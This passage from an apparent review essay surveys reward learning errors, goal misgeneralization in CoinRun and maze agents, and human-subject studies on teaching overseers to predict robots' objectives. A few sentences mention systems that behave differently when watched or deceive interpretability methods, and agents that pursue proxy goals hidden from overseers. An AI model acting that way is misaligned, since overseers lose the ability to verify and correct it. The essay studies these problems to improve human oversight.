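*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm a slight confusion of this kind can do. Its example has three states: a common state worth 0, an instrumental goal worth −1 and a terminal goal worth a large amount, M. In each state the agent can try to move on or to stay. Attempts to leave the common state usually fail, so the agent spends a long time there before it reaches the instrumental goal. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, which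 sends it back to the common state even if it tries to stay.

Let M be 20, and let the agent spend an average of 98 steps in the common state. A full cycle then takes 100 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Suppose a program has learned the reward function correctly, except that it values the instrumental goal at 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will therefore stay there forever and lose a point every step under the true reward, the worst result possible. Any learned value above about 0.2, which is 1% of the terminal goal's value, has the same effect.

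Errors like this arise easily because people consider the future when they choose. Someone comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer the one that ends at the instrumental goal, knowing that the terminal goal comes next. A common method of learning rewards from such comparisons assumes that people consider only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this method learns how much future reward to expect from each situation and treats that as the reward itself.

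They see the same pattern in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Potential-based shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this problem because staying still earns no extra reward and going back loses as much as going forward gained.

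The proofs are about programs learning from people, but an overseer watching the three-state agent would face the same ambiguity, because every run that reaches the terminal goal passes through the instrumental goal first.

### Objectives that agree throughout training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when two objectives call for the same behaviour in training and the system learns the wrong one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they put the coin in random places instead, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the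 end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The coin was often in the way, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was partly aiming for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the small difference between the scores to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. In their own version of the experiment, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed.

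Levels where two objectives agree can't reveal which one an agent has learned. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that in two cheese-finding tasks, all the training methods it compared scored highly on such levels. The methods differed only when the cheese was somewhere that separated the objectives.

Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between every pair of objectives, either. An agent that headed for tall walls would also run past the coin, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "go right" was the better explanation. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The goal in training was always both yellow and a line, so an overseer could have watched every training run without learning whether the agent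 would follow colour or shape.

Sometimes running a system for longer reveals the difference. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples on a grid while avoiding monsters, and it could also collect shields for protection. Its training runs lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it gathered fewer apples. From the short runs alone, an overseer couldn't have told whether shields were a means or an end.

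### What narrows the gap

More varied training can prevent some of these failures. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue it. A maze agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner needed more variety. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

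Varied environments also help an observer. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to one cell of a grid, x. Another cell, y, might carry a smaller reward, which the agent collects only when y is on the way. An experimenter can test for this reward by adding walls that change the distances to x and y. If the agent goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, the experimenter learns something about how the two rewards compare.

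Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can create any environment needs very few, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The first experiments make the agent choose between pairs of situations, many pairs at a time, until the best and worst emerge. Later ones make it choose between each remaining situation and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds to narrow down that situation's value. Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls on a 10×10 grid. With a single maze, even the best estimate was off by more than 5 points, when the largest reward was 10. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which watching two experts with the same reward function in sufficiently different environments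 is enough to determine that function up to a constant.

These results assume that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward function everywhere. Any lesson based only on behaviour fails if the system behaves differently when someone is watching, however varied the examples.

Interpretability methods analyse a system's internal computations, which could provide evidence missing from its behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest using these methods to select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, but warn that this could instead produce a model that deceives the methods too.

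Knowledge of training helps an overseer list the objectives a system might have learned. In CoinRun, anyone who knew that the coin was always at the right-hand end in training could have suspected that the agent had learned to go right. If the list is short, a single answer from the overseer may be enough to correct the system. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to produce two candidate reward functions for CoinRun, and a person could choose between them by comparing two images. After training on the correct one, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

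But a list of candidates doesn't show which one a system has learned. The maze agent could have followed either colour or shape, and its preference for colour came from how its network learned. Shah and colleagues argue that predicting such preferences will require a better understanding of how networks generalize.

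## Do people infer objectives the way the theory assumes?

The theory of teaching reward functions assumes a learner who treats each demonstration as an efficient way of pursuing some objective and works backwards to that objective. People do reason roughly like this when the objective is a place to reach. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed volunteers at MIT a dot moving through a simple maze and asked them which of three marked destinations it was heading for. They compared the answers with a calculation that uses Bayes' rule:

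P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with that goal would move as the dot did, assuming the agent usually, but not always, takes efficient routes. The second is how likely the goal was before the dot moved. In some mazes, a gap in a wall created a shortcut to destination B. When the dot went around the wall instead, people rated destination A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well.

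The table gives the correlation between people's average ratings and two sets of predictions, one from the best version of the calculation and the other from a simple rule that the dot is heading for whatever it last moved towards.

| Task | People | Calculation | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal partway along a path | 16 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| See a whole path, then judge the goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
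| Predict the path from a new starting point | 23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The third task is the closest to an overseer's. People watched a dot reach its destination from up to four starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new one. If the dot had repeatedly detoured through the same spot, they expected it to do so again, which the simple rule could not explain.

These are averages over all participants, so they could hide disagreement. If half the participants were sure of A and half were sure of B, the average would match a calculation that gave each destination 50%. The instructions also described the dots as members of an intelligent alien species, so people didn't have to decide whether the dots had goals. People may assume goals easily, since, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children by the age of five explain actions as plans to gain the most for the least effort.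 But the delivery robot's overseer already knows where it is going and has to learn how much mud it will cross to get there. The maze experiments didn't test whether people can infer a trade-off like this.

### Five inexact learners

Huang and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Its reward function had five features: closeness to another car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. They chose weights that made the car not overly cautious about other cars. They produced 21,216 environments by varying the car's goal and the position and speed of one other vehicle.

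In three kinds of environment, the car had to choose between two strategies. When merging into an occupied lane, it could go ahead of the other vehicle or behind it. When a vehicle was in front, it could stay behind or pass. When one was following too closely, it could speed up or change lanes. In all other environments, the car could reach its goal without interacting with the other vehicle.

The algorithm that chose the examples needed a model of the learner. Each model started with a range of candidate reward weights, all equally likely. After each new example, it multiplied each candidate's probability by how well that candidate explained the example. The exact learner multiplied by 1 if the car's run was optimal under the candidate weights and by 0 otherwise, which is the same as eliminating reward functions by inequalities.

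The approximate learners allowed for people's inability to judge whether a run is exactly optimal. They measured the distance d between the run they saw and the best run under the candidate weights, and used it in one of two ways:

- Deterministic: keep the candidate if d is no more than a threshold τ, and discard it otherwise.
- Probabilistic: multiply the candidate's probability by e^(−λd), so that a larger distance makes it less likely but never impossible.

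Huang and colleagues measured distance in three ways. Reward distance is the difference between the two runs' scores under the candidate weights. Euclidean distance is how far apart the car would be in the two runs, averaged over time. Strategy distance is zero if both runs follow the same strategy, such as merging behind, and infinite if they don't.

These can disagree in the delivery robot example. Suppose the robot takes the eight-step route around the mud, and an overseer is considering a mud penalty of 1.9 steps. Under that penalty, the direct route would score −7.9 and the route around −8, so the robot should have gone through the mud. An exact learner discards the candidate penalty, but a learner who can't distinguish scores that differ by 0.1 keeps it. A learner who compares the routes on a map will probably discard it, because the two routes pass through different cells.

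With strategy distance, the deterministic and probabilistic rules give the same result, so there were five different approximate learners. For each one, the algorithm repeatedly added the environment that most increased the modelled learner's belief in the true weights, up to ten environments. For the exact learner, it stopped after one environment, because a single run there eliminated every other set of weights under consideration. Each of them would have made the car drive at least slightly differently.

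Huang and colleagues had no human data for setting τ and λ. They expected people to benefit from several examples, so they chose the values that made the algorithm show the largest number of different examples, as long as the later ones still raised the learner's belief by at least 0.1. The five models are therefore informed guesses about human learners, which the experiment then tested.

### What people predicted

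Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and kept the 161 who could say afterwards what the car's two possible goals were. Each person saw the examples chosen for one of the six learner models. The test had six new traffic situations, one for each strategy in the three kinds of environment that forced a choice. For each, people saw four possible runs, picked the one that best matched the car's driving style, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer scored the confidence rating and a wrong answer scored its negative, so confident mistakes were penalized most.

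People taught with most of the approximate models did little better than people taught with the exact model, even though they saw more examples. Those taught with the best one, the deterministic model with Euclidean distance, scored significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). But Huang and colleagues picked this model for the comparison after seeing how all five had done. The best of five tends to look good partly by luck, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require p < 0.01.

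They next compared the models with a car that doesn't choose its examples. They generated 1,000 random sets of eight environments, ranked them by how informative they would be to an exact learner, and showed the middle-ranked set to another 28 people. The best approximate model still taught people more than the random set, but not significantly (p = 0.23), and the exact model's example appeared to teach them less. With about 30 people per group, a test like this has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. Choosing examples well could therefore have a moderate benefit, but this result doesn't show that it does.

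In simulations, every set of examples, including the random one, taught an exact learner perfectly. If people were exact learners, all the groups should have done equally well, whichever set they saw.

### Seeing only one strategy

Huang and colleagues found that a group's score had almost no relation to the number of examples it saw (r = 0.03) and was much more strongly related to which strategies those examples included. People who had seen the car merge ahead of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to expect it to always merge ahead. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all.

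An exact learner could not react this way, because a true example can eliminate only wrong weights. The delivery robot's overseer would make the same mistake if she saw it go around mud several times and concluded that it never drives through. Set cover would normally prevent this, because on a grid the robot has to show both choices to supply both inequalities. In the driving simulator, one run was enough to identify the weights, so showing a second strategy was mathematically unnecessary.

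Huang and colleagues measured this pattern by counting the "helpful" examples for each test question. The count was the number of times people had seen the strategy in question or, if they had never seen it, minus the number of times they had seen the opposite strategy. It correlated strongly with scores (r = 0.83). But the researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, so it was bound to fit to some extent. The correlation is also between group averages, which are usually less noisy than individual scores, so the count would predict one overseer's answers less well.

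Huang and colleagues then tested the idea more fairly in a new experiment. They used the best approximate model to choose examples until more would barely change the learner's belief, then added examples of any missing strategies. For a second set, they picked one example at random from each of eight strategy groups. Across the two conditions, 53 people passed the attention check, and the researchers compared them with the earlier groups.

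People who saw the model's examples with coverage scored significantly higher than those who saw the original random set (p = 0.049). Adding coverage to the random set did not significantly improve scores (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the learner model contributes something beyond coverage, but they don't report a test comparing the two new sets directly. They also acknowledge that they didn't correct the 0.049 result for multiple comparisons, and almost any correction would put it above 0.05. They report a marginal effect of coverage overall (p = 0.07), but the statistic printed beside it, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.18.

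The test's design also favoured coverage because it counted each strategy equally. If a car merges ahead 99 times out of 100, a passenger would lose little by expecting it to always do so. But the remaining case may be the one that matters to an overseer who has to certify the car, so equal weighting suits her better.

One explanation Huang and colleagues consider is that people first decide which strategy the car will use, which requires having seen each strategy, and then fill in the details. Another is that people learn what the car does in each kind of situation without inferring a reward function. In the 2019 journal version of the study, they conclude that the original candidate models don't fully capture how people extrapolate, and they propose a stronger learner model.

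### Copying instead of inferring

An overseer can predict what a system will do without thinking about its objectives, by recalling the most similar situation she has seen and expecting the system to do the same thing again. When a program predicts this way, researchers call it imitation learning.

Children copy actions without regard to their purpose. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment by Horner and Whiten in which three- and four-year-olds copied every action they had seen, while chimpanzees skipped the ones that weren't needed to reach the goal. The experiment looked at what children did themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about how adults predict what a machine will do.

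Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) studied prediction directly in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They began with two programs that tried to reconstruct a policy from a summary, meaning a small set of examples. One program inferred a reward function and planned with it. The other assigned actions to new situations based on how similar they were to situations in the summary. The researchers chose examples for the first program with a version of Set Cover Optimal Teaching. For the second, they repeatedly added the example that left the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

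They ran the programs on a grid with five colours of tile, a small Pac-Man maze, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the policy switches two drugs on or off according to six blood measurements. Imitation reconstructed the HIV and Pac-Man policies more accurately, and reward inference did better on the coloured grid. In nearly every case, each program did best with the examples chosen for it. On the questions that Lage and colleagues later put to people, the programs got between 67% and 100% right with matching summaries and between 11% and 33% with mismatched ones. The researchers had selected summaries and questions that preserved this contrast, so the human experiment had a good chance of detecting it.

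They recruited 147 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned each to either the HIV simulator or the grid, with one of the two summaries. Participants could see the summary while they predicted nine actions, so they didn't have to remember it.

| Task | Summary chosen for imitation | Summary chosen for reward inference | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
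| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described some form of copying, such as comparing blood levels with those in the summary. Only one person described working out what a treatment was for. The summary chosen for imitation helped them significantly, by about one extra correct answer in nine.

Lage and colleagues had expected reward inference to be harder in this task because people would struggle to work out how the drugs change the blood measurements. On a grid, people can easily see where a step to the left leads. An overseer who doesn't know what an action will do has little basis for inferring why the system chose it, so how much people infer rewards in a navigation experiment may be a poor guide to how much they would do so with other kinds of system.

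On the grid, 27% of people described inferring rewards and 15% described copying, while the other descriptions were too vague to classify. The 20 people who inferred rewards got 66% of the answers right, and the 11 who copied got 27% right. The study didn't assign people to these approaches, so the figures don't show that telling the second group to think about rewards would have helped. Someone who had spotted that the agent was heading for blue tiles could both predict its moves and describe its goal, while someone who was lost might have fallen back on copying.

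The grid results also count against the claim that a summary should match the learner. The program that inferred rewards got 22% of the questions right with the imitation summary and 100% with the summary matched to it. The people who inferred rewards did about as well with either summary. Only 20 people were in this group across the two summaries, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from matching, but their results don't suggest a difference as large as the program's.

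### What people say they are doing

Narayan's study, dated May 2025 and published online in August 2026, collected people's explanations while they were learning. The 39 participants, recruited through the research site Prolific, learned to predict the behaviour of the delivery robot and another simulated robot that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. Plain coloured shapes replaced features such as mud and charging stations so that people wouldn't guess the features' value from everyday experience.

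Everyone saw the same demonstrations, took practice tests and received feedback on wrong answers. In the practice tests, a control group of 14 only predicted the robot's route. A second group of 13 also explained their predictions. A third group of 12 saw an incorrect route, explained what was wrong with it, then gave and explained the correct one. Narayan took most of the incorrect routes from common mistakes in an earlier study. School pupils who correct errors this way tend to remember more later, and the experiment tested whether people learning about robots do too.

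The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many routes they predicted correctly, either straight after the lesson (p = 0.53) or when 30 of them returned 24 to 36 hours later (p = 0.87). Average scores rose between the two tests in both groups that gave explanations and fell in the control group, which Narayan interprets as a sign of better retention. That difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.59), and five of the 13 people in the second group didn't take the later test, compared with two in each of the others.

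With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, more than one standard deviation. Narayan estimates that a conclusive study would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40. The experiment neither supports nor rules out a useful benefit from explanations or incorrect examples.

The explanations themselves say more about how people reason. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type, and agreed on 78% of those that both had read. Narayan then classified each of the 25 people in the two explaining groups by the type they gave most often:

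- 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs. One was "testing my theory of green's value".
- Four restated the task, for instance that the robot had to reach its destination.
- Three mostly described how confident or confused they felt.
- Two mainly copied earlier demonstrations.
- One fitted none of these descriptions.

With 25 people, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who reason mainly about rewards is about 41% to 77%. Most of the evidence for this kind of reasoning in Narayan's study also comes from conditions that encouraged it. The lessons isolated one trade-off at a time and corrected people's mistakes, and having to justify each route may have made people consider downsides they would otherwise have ignored. The 14 people in the control group, who gave no explanations, might have reasoned differently. People who reasoned about rewards predicted better than most of the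 others, as they did on Lage and colleagues' grid, but in both studies they may simply have been the people who understood the task.

### Features that people add

Even people who do infer rewards may not use the features the theory assumes. Lage and colleagues told participants that the grid agent navigated only by tile colour, yet some concluded that it was trying to reach the centre of the screen. In the HIV task, some people compared the overall shapes of the bar charts instead of the separate measurements. A teacher who chooses examples to teach the colour weights can't anticipate what people will conclude about the centre of the screen.

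Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, found something similar when they interviewed nine people watching a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake. Some said that it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, but its reward function didn't include safety. Falling through the ice ended the run without a reward, so these observers had mistaken a way of earning the reward for part of the objective.

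The interviews also suggest that goals aren't the first thing people think of. Hilpert and colleagues counted 50 remarks about how the agent made decisions and 36 about what it knew, but only 23 about its goals. This agent was still learning and often made mistakes, so people had more mistakes to talk about than they would have had with a finished system.

### From these participants to overseers

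The people in these studies were volunteers at MIT, bachelor's students and paid online workers. Most spent a single session with simulated agents, and a wrong prediction cost them at most a small bonus. A safety engineer might be a more exact learner because she has more time, more knowledge of the system and more reason to be careful. But she also has to learn about systems with many more features than a coloured grid, and the HIV task suggests that people turn to copying when they can't work out what an action will lead to. None of these experiments shows which influence is stronger.

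Since people differ even on the same task, knowing how the average person learns may not help much in teaching a particular overseer. Lage and colleagues therefore suggest involving the person in choosing the examples. A teacher could start with a question on which copying and reward inference give different answers. Suppose an overseer has seen the delivery robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, then drive through a patch when avoiding it would have taken four. The next grid has three patches in a row, and going round them again takes four extra steps. If she copies the closest example, she will expect the robot to drive through. If she has inferred that the robot treats each patch as at least as bad as two extra steps, she will work out that three are at least as bad as six and expect it to go round.

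## How should examples be selected and ordered for people?

The smallest set of examples that identifies an objective is rarely the best for teaching a person. Small sets work by showing choices between nearly tied options, such as the longest detour that the delivery robot will make around mud and the shortest one that it won't. But a person has to notice that the options were nearly tied, work out what that implies and remember it while watching the next example.

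### Memory and borderline cases

*Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014) studied the effect of limited memory with a much simpler task than learning a robot's objective. People learned from examples to sort horizontal lines into short and long. As in the earlier cut-off problem, an ideal learner needs only one example just below the boundary and one just above it.

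The researchers assumed that people judge a new line by comparing it with the examples they remember:

P(long) = L^γ / (L^γ + S^γ)

L is the line's total similarity to the remembered long lines, and S is its total similarity to the short ones, each with a constant added for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ reflects how much of their memory people draw on. When γ is large, even a small difference between L and S makes the answer nearly certain, while a smaller γ makes it more random. Patil and colleagues estimated γ at 4.8 from earlier data on people, and used 48 for a learner with practically unlimited memory.

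Suppose someone has seen ten short lines and ten long ones, all close to the boundary, with the short ones at 0.435 and the long ones at 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. A line at 0.9 is plainly long, but the formula predicts only a 67% chance that the person will call it long, because it is almost as similar to the remembered short lines as to the long ones. If the examples had been at 0.1 and 0.9, the chance would be 99%. The learner with unlimited memory would almost always be right in both cases.

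Patil and colleagues used the formula to predict error rates after 20 examples of different kinds. No learner can get below 21.6%, because the test lines don't always belong to the category their length suggests.

| Examples | Limited memory | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread out | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Close to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |

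They then ran the experiment with 600 people on Mechanical Turk, who saw the examples one at a time and sorted 60 test lines. The results resembled the limited-memory column. People did best with examples that were far from the boundary or spread out, and worst with borderline ones. They did significantly worse with borderline examples than with random ones, even though some of the random examples had labels that broke the rule. 97% of participants could pick the longer of two borderline lines shown side by side, so eyesight doesn't explain the result.

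However, clear examples can mislead an overseer about the size of a penalty. In the experiment, the boundary was exactly halfway between the two groups of examples, so people could find it by guessing the midpoint. Suppose an overseer sees the delivery robot make a two-step detour around mud, then drive through mud when the detour would have taken ten steps. If she guesses the midpoint, she will put the penalty at six steps and wrongly expect the robot to make a four-step detour. She can tell that the robot avoids mud, but to learn how large the penalty is, she needs examples with detour lengths closer to it.

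### From simple to complex

One obvious plan is to start with easy examples and work up to the close calls. Lee and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this in 2021 with the delivery robot and two other simulated robots. They considered a demonstration more informative if it left fewer reward weights possible. They sorted the demonstrations into six groups by this measure, then built each lesson by drawing from every other group in order of increasing informativeness.

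They also tried to make each demonstration easy to take in by choosing, where they could, the one that looked most like the previous demonstration and had the least clutter. For example, a lesson might keep the robot and the package in the same places and add one patch of mud, so that only the mud could explain the new route.

Their first experiment tested whether more informative demonstrations teach people more. Fifty-four people recruited through Prolific each watched two or three demonstrations per robot and then predicted its route on six new grids. People who saw the sets chosen by Set Cover Optimal Teaching got 61% right, compared with 65% for moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the least informative. The differences weren't significant, and with 18 people per group, only a large difference would have been. Still, an ideal learner would have done best with the set-cover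 demonstrations, and people showed no sign of doing so. They also tended to rate the more informative demonstrations as less informative.

In the second experiment, 108 people saw five demonstrations per robot. One group saw them in order from simple to complex, another saw the same ones in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative ones. The first two groups had almost identical scores. The third group did better on hard tests, with 46% right against 34% for the simple-to-complex group (p = 0.05), but slightly worse on the other tests, so the overall averages were about the same.

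Lee and colleagues suspect that some people copied the demonstrations instead of inferring weights. Highly informative demonstrations look like hard tests, so people could do well on hard tests by copying the closest demonstration. In optional comments, descriptions of inferring rewards were more common in the second experiment (68%) than in the first (32%). This may mean that people need several examples before they start to reason this way, though only 47 comments were relevant.

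Presentation made a bigger difference than order. Half of the people in the second experiment saw uncluttered demonstrations that changed little from one to the next, and the other half saw cluttered ones that changed a lot. On hard tests, the first group got 45% right and the second got 31% (p < 0.001). Unlike an ideal learner, a person has to use attention to work out that a patch of mud is irrelevant.

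### Starting from what the person expects

How much a demonstration teaches also depends on what the person expected the robot to do. Set cover compares the robot's route with alternatives that take one different action and then return to the robot's usual policy. Nobody would expect some of these routes, such as one that avoids the mud at first and then drives through it. Lee and colleagues argued in 2022 that people instead imagine a whole route that makes sense for some objective.

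Someone who has seen the delivery robot make a two-step detour around mud may expect it to make a four-step one. When it drives straight through the mud instead, she is surprised and learns an upper limit on the penalty for mud.

The 2022 method looks for such surprises. It samples from the weights that a person might believe in. For every possible demonstration, it compares the robot's actual route with the route that each sampled belief would predict. It then shows the demonstration that would eliminate the largest share of the remaining beliefs, updates what the person should now believe, and repeats.

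Lee and colleagues compared this method with their earlier one in a study of 216 participants, and analysed data from 212. The new method raised scores on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048), but lowered them on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Overall scores didn't differ significantly. Participants also rated the surprising demonstrations as taking more effort to understand, and replayed them slightly more often.

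The experiment also tested whether it helps to introduce features gradually. Half of the participants learned about mud and steps before moving on to recharging and steps, and then saw all three together. This had no significant effect on average, but the results for the four groups are more revealing:

| Demonstrations | Features introduced gradually | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
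| Earlier method | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Earlier method | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Chosen to surprise | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |
| Chosen to surprise | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |

The drop on easy tests came entirely from people who saw surprising demonstrations without a gradual introduction. People who got a gradual introduction as well did as well as anyone on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones, although they also reported the most effort. An overseer may therefore be able to learn hard cases without getting worse at easy ones. This pattern needs a new experiment to confirm it, because the groups' overall scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.12). Also, to keep the lessons the same length, the researchers gave the group that did worse on easy tests somewhat less informative demonstrations of two of the robots than the method would normally choose.

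Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein turn surprise into a formula in a short paper that Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025) published in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume. They score each action in a possible demonstration by

P(action | true reward) / average P(action | reward the person may believe in)

Suppose the delivery robot has a 90% chance of driving through the mud, but the overseer's current beliefs give this an average chance of 30%. Showing her this action scores 3, the ratio of the two. An action whose probability she already estimates correctly scores 1. The method looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total score, with later actions counting for less.

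Its main advantage over earlier Bayesian methods, including the one Huang and colleagues used for the self-driving car, is that the true reward function doesn't have to be on a predefined list of candidates. So far, it has been tested only with a simulated learner, on a small grid with three goals. Since surprising demonstrations can make people worse at easy tests, a method that always looks for more surprise may need to start with less surprising demonstrations when the learners are people.

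### Tests and remedial examples

The 2022 method assumes that people learn everything each demonstration implies. If someone misses what an early one implies, the later ones build on beliefs she doesn't have. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) therefore adds tests during the lesson and uses the answers to decide what to show next.

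They used a particle filter to track what a person probably believes. The filter is a collection of guesses, called particles, each with a plausibility score. Here each particle is one set of reward weights that the person might attribute to the robot. After a demonstration, particles that fit it keep their scores, and the others lose more the worse they fit. The filter then rescales the scores to add up to 1 and, when a few particles dominate, draws a new set around the plausible ones.

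In a simplified version, three particles represent mud penalties of one, three and six steps. They start out equally plausible, and a particle's plausibility halves for every step by which it fails to fit an example.

| | One step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the robot makes a two-step detour | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After it drives through instead of making a four-step detour | 29% | 57% | 14% |
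| After the person wrongly predicts a four-step detour | 8% | 62% | 31% |

The wrong prediction more than doubles the plausibility of a six-step penalty, so the filter allows that the person may have missed the point of the previous demonstration. With strict inequalities, the demonstration and her answer together would rule out every penalty except exactly four steps.

Each lesson covers a small group of related facts, such as the limits on the penalty for mud. The person watches the demonstrations, then predicts the robot's route on different, more cluttered grids, which makes it harder to copy what she saw. If she gets one wrong, she sees the right answer and a simple demonstration of the fact she missed, then takes another test. If she fails that too, she gets more tests with corrections until she succeeds.

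Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people through Prolific and analysed the results of 204, in three groups of 68. One group only watched demonstrations, another also took tests and saw the right answers, and the third had the full method with remedial examples. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same for each group. Everyone then predicted routes on new grids, and the researchers measured the regret of each prediction.

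Average regret was 0.42 for people who only watched and 0.24 for those taught with the full method, a 43% reduction (p = 0.027). Most of the improvement came from the harder of two tasks, in which a robot could use a skateboard. Regret on that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

The group with tests but no remedial examples averaged 0.29, which wasn't significantly different from either of the others. So the experiment doesn't establish that remedial examples add anything to tests with corrections, and it didn't test the particle filter separately. People in both tested groups had practised predicting routes, the same skill the final test measured. Some of the improvement could have come from that practice rather than from a better understanding of the robot's objective, though practice may still be a good way to train an overseer.

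In the skateboard task, people who took tests without further help also rated the lesson as harder to use than did people who only watched (p = 0.006), and several wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

### Asking people whether they understand

After each lesson, Lee and colleagues asked people whether they felt they understood the robot's strategy. The answers didn't differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.41), even though the groups' predictions did. An evaluation based only on that question would have given no reason to prefer the full method.

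People gave the delivery task an average rating of 3.90 out of 5 and the harder skateboard task 3.34, so the ratings carried some information. But everyone learned both tasks and could compare them, whereas each person experienced only one teaching method. Without a better lesson to compare against, people can't easily tell what theirs left out, and most overseers would be in the same position.

The 2021 experiments support the same conclusion. The uncluttered demonstrations that helped people with hard tests also led them to report more effort and puzzlement. Lee and colleagues partly blame the wording of their questions, since one person who reported effort meant the effort of remembering that the robot could quit. People who noticed the difficult part of the problem may also have felt more puzzled than those who missed it.

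An overseer's general feeling that she understands the system is weak evidence that she can predict what it will do, so it is more useful to ask her about specific cases. In both the 2021 and 2022 studies, people were less confident about their predictions on harder tests, with correlations of −0.40 and −0.36. An overseer's doubts about a particular case can therefore help a teacher decide what to show her next.

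### Examples that people request

An overseer who has doubts could also choose some examples herself. *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022) compared examples chosen by a system, examples requested by the learner, and a mixture. The 24 participants, recruited at Rice University, learned about three simulated robots, one under each arrangement. They had 25 examples per robot, each showing one situation and the robot's next move. To request an example, they set up a situation on the screen and asked what the robot would do.

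Afterwards, people predicted the robot's next move in 20 situations and ranked its objectives. Scores were higher with the mixture than with system-chosen examples for all three robots. Qian and Unhelkar report the biggest difference for a robot that sorts recycling, where people averaged 90% with the mixture and 68% with system-chosen examples. But only eight people learned about each robot under each arrangement, and the three arrangements didn't differ significantly overall for predictions (p = 0.17) or for objectives (p = 0.22).

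The system-chosen examples in this comparison came from Huang and colleagues' algorithm, while the mixture included quizzes and used a new algorithm that plans several examples ahead. Any benefit of the mixture could come from those differences instead of from letting people ask.

People did about as well when they requested every example as they did with the mixture, which suggests that they could often identify gaps in their own knowledge. One participant said custom examples "allowed me to test my hypothesis" about the robot's priorities. Three quarters of participants wanted both kinds of example and wanted to decide the proportions themselves. But people can only ask about situations that occur to them, so requests alone could miss behaviour they have no reason to suspect.

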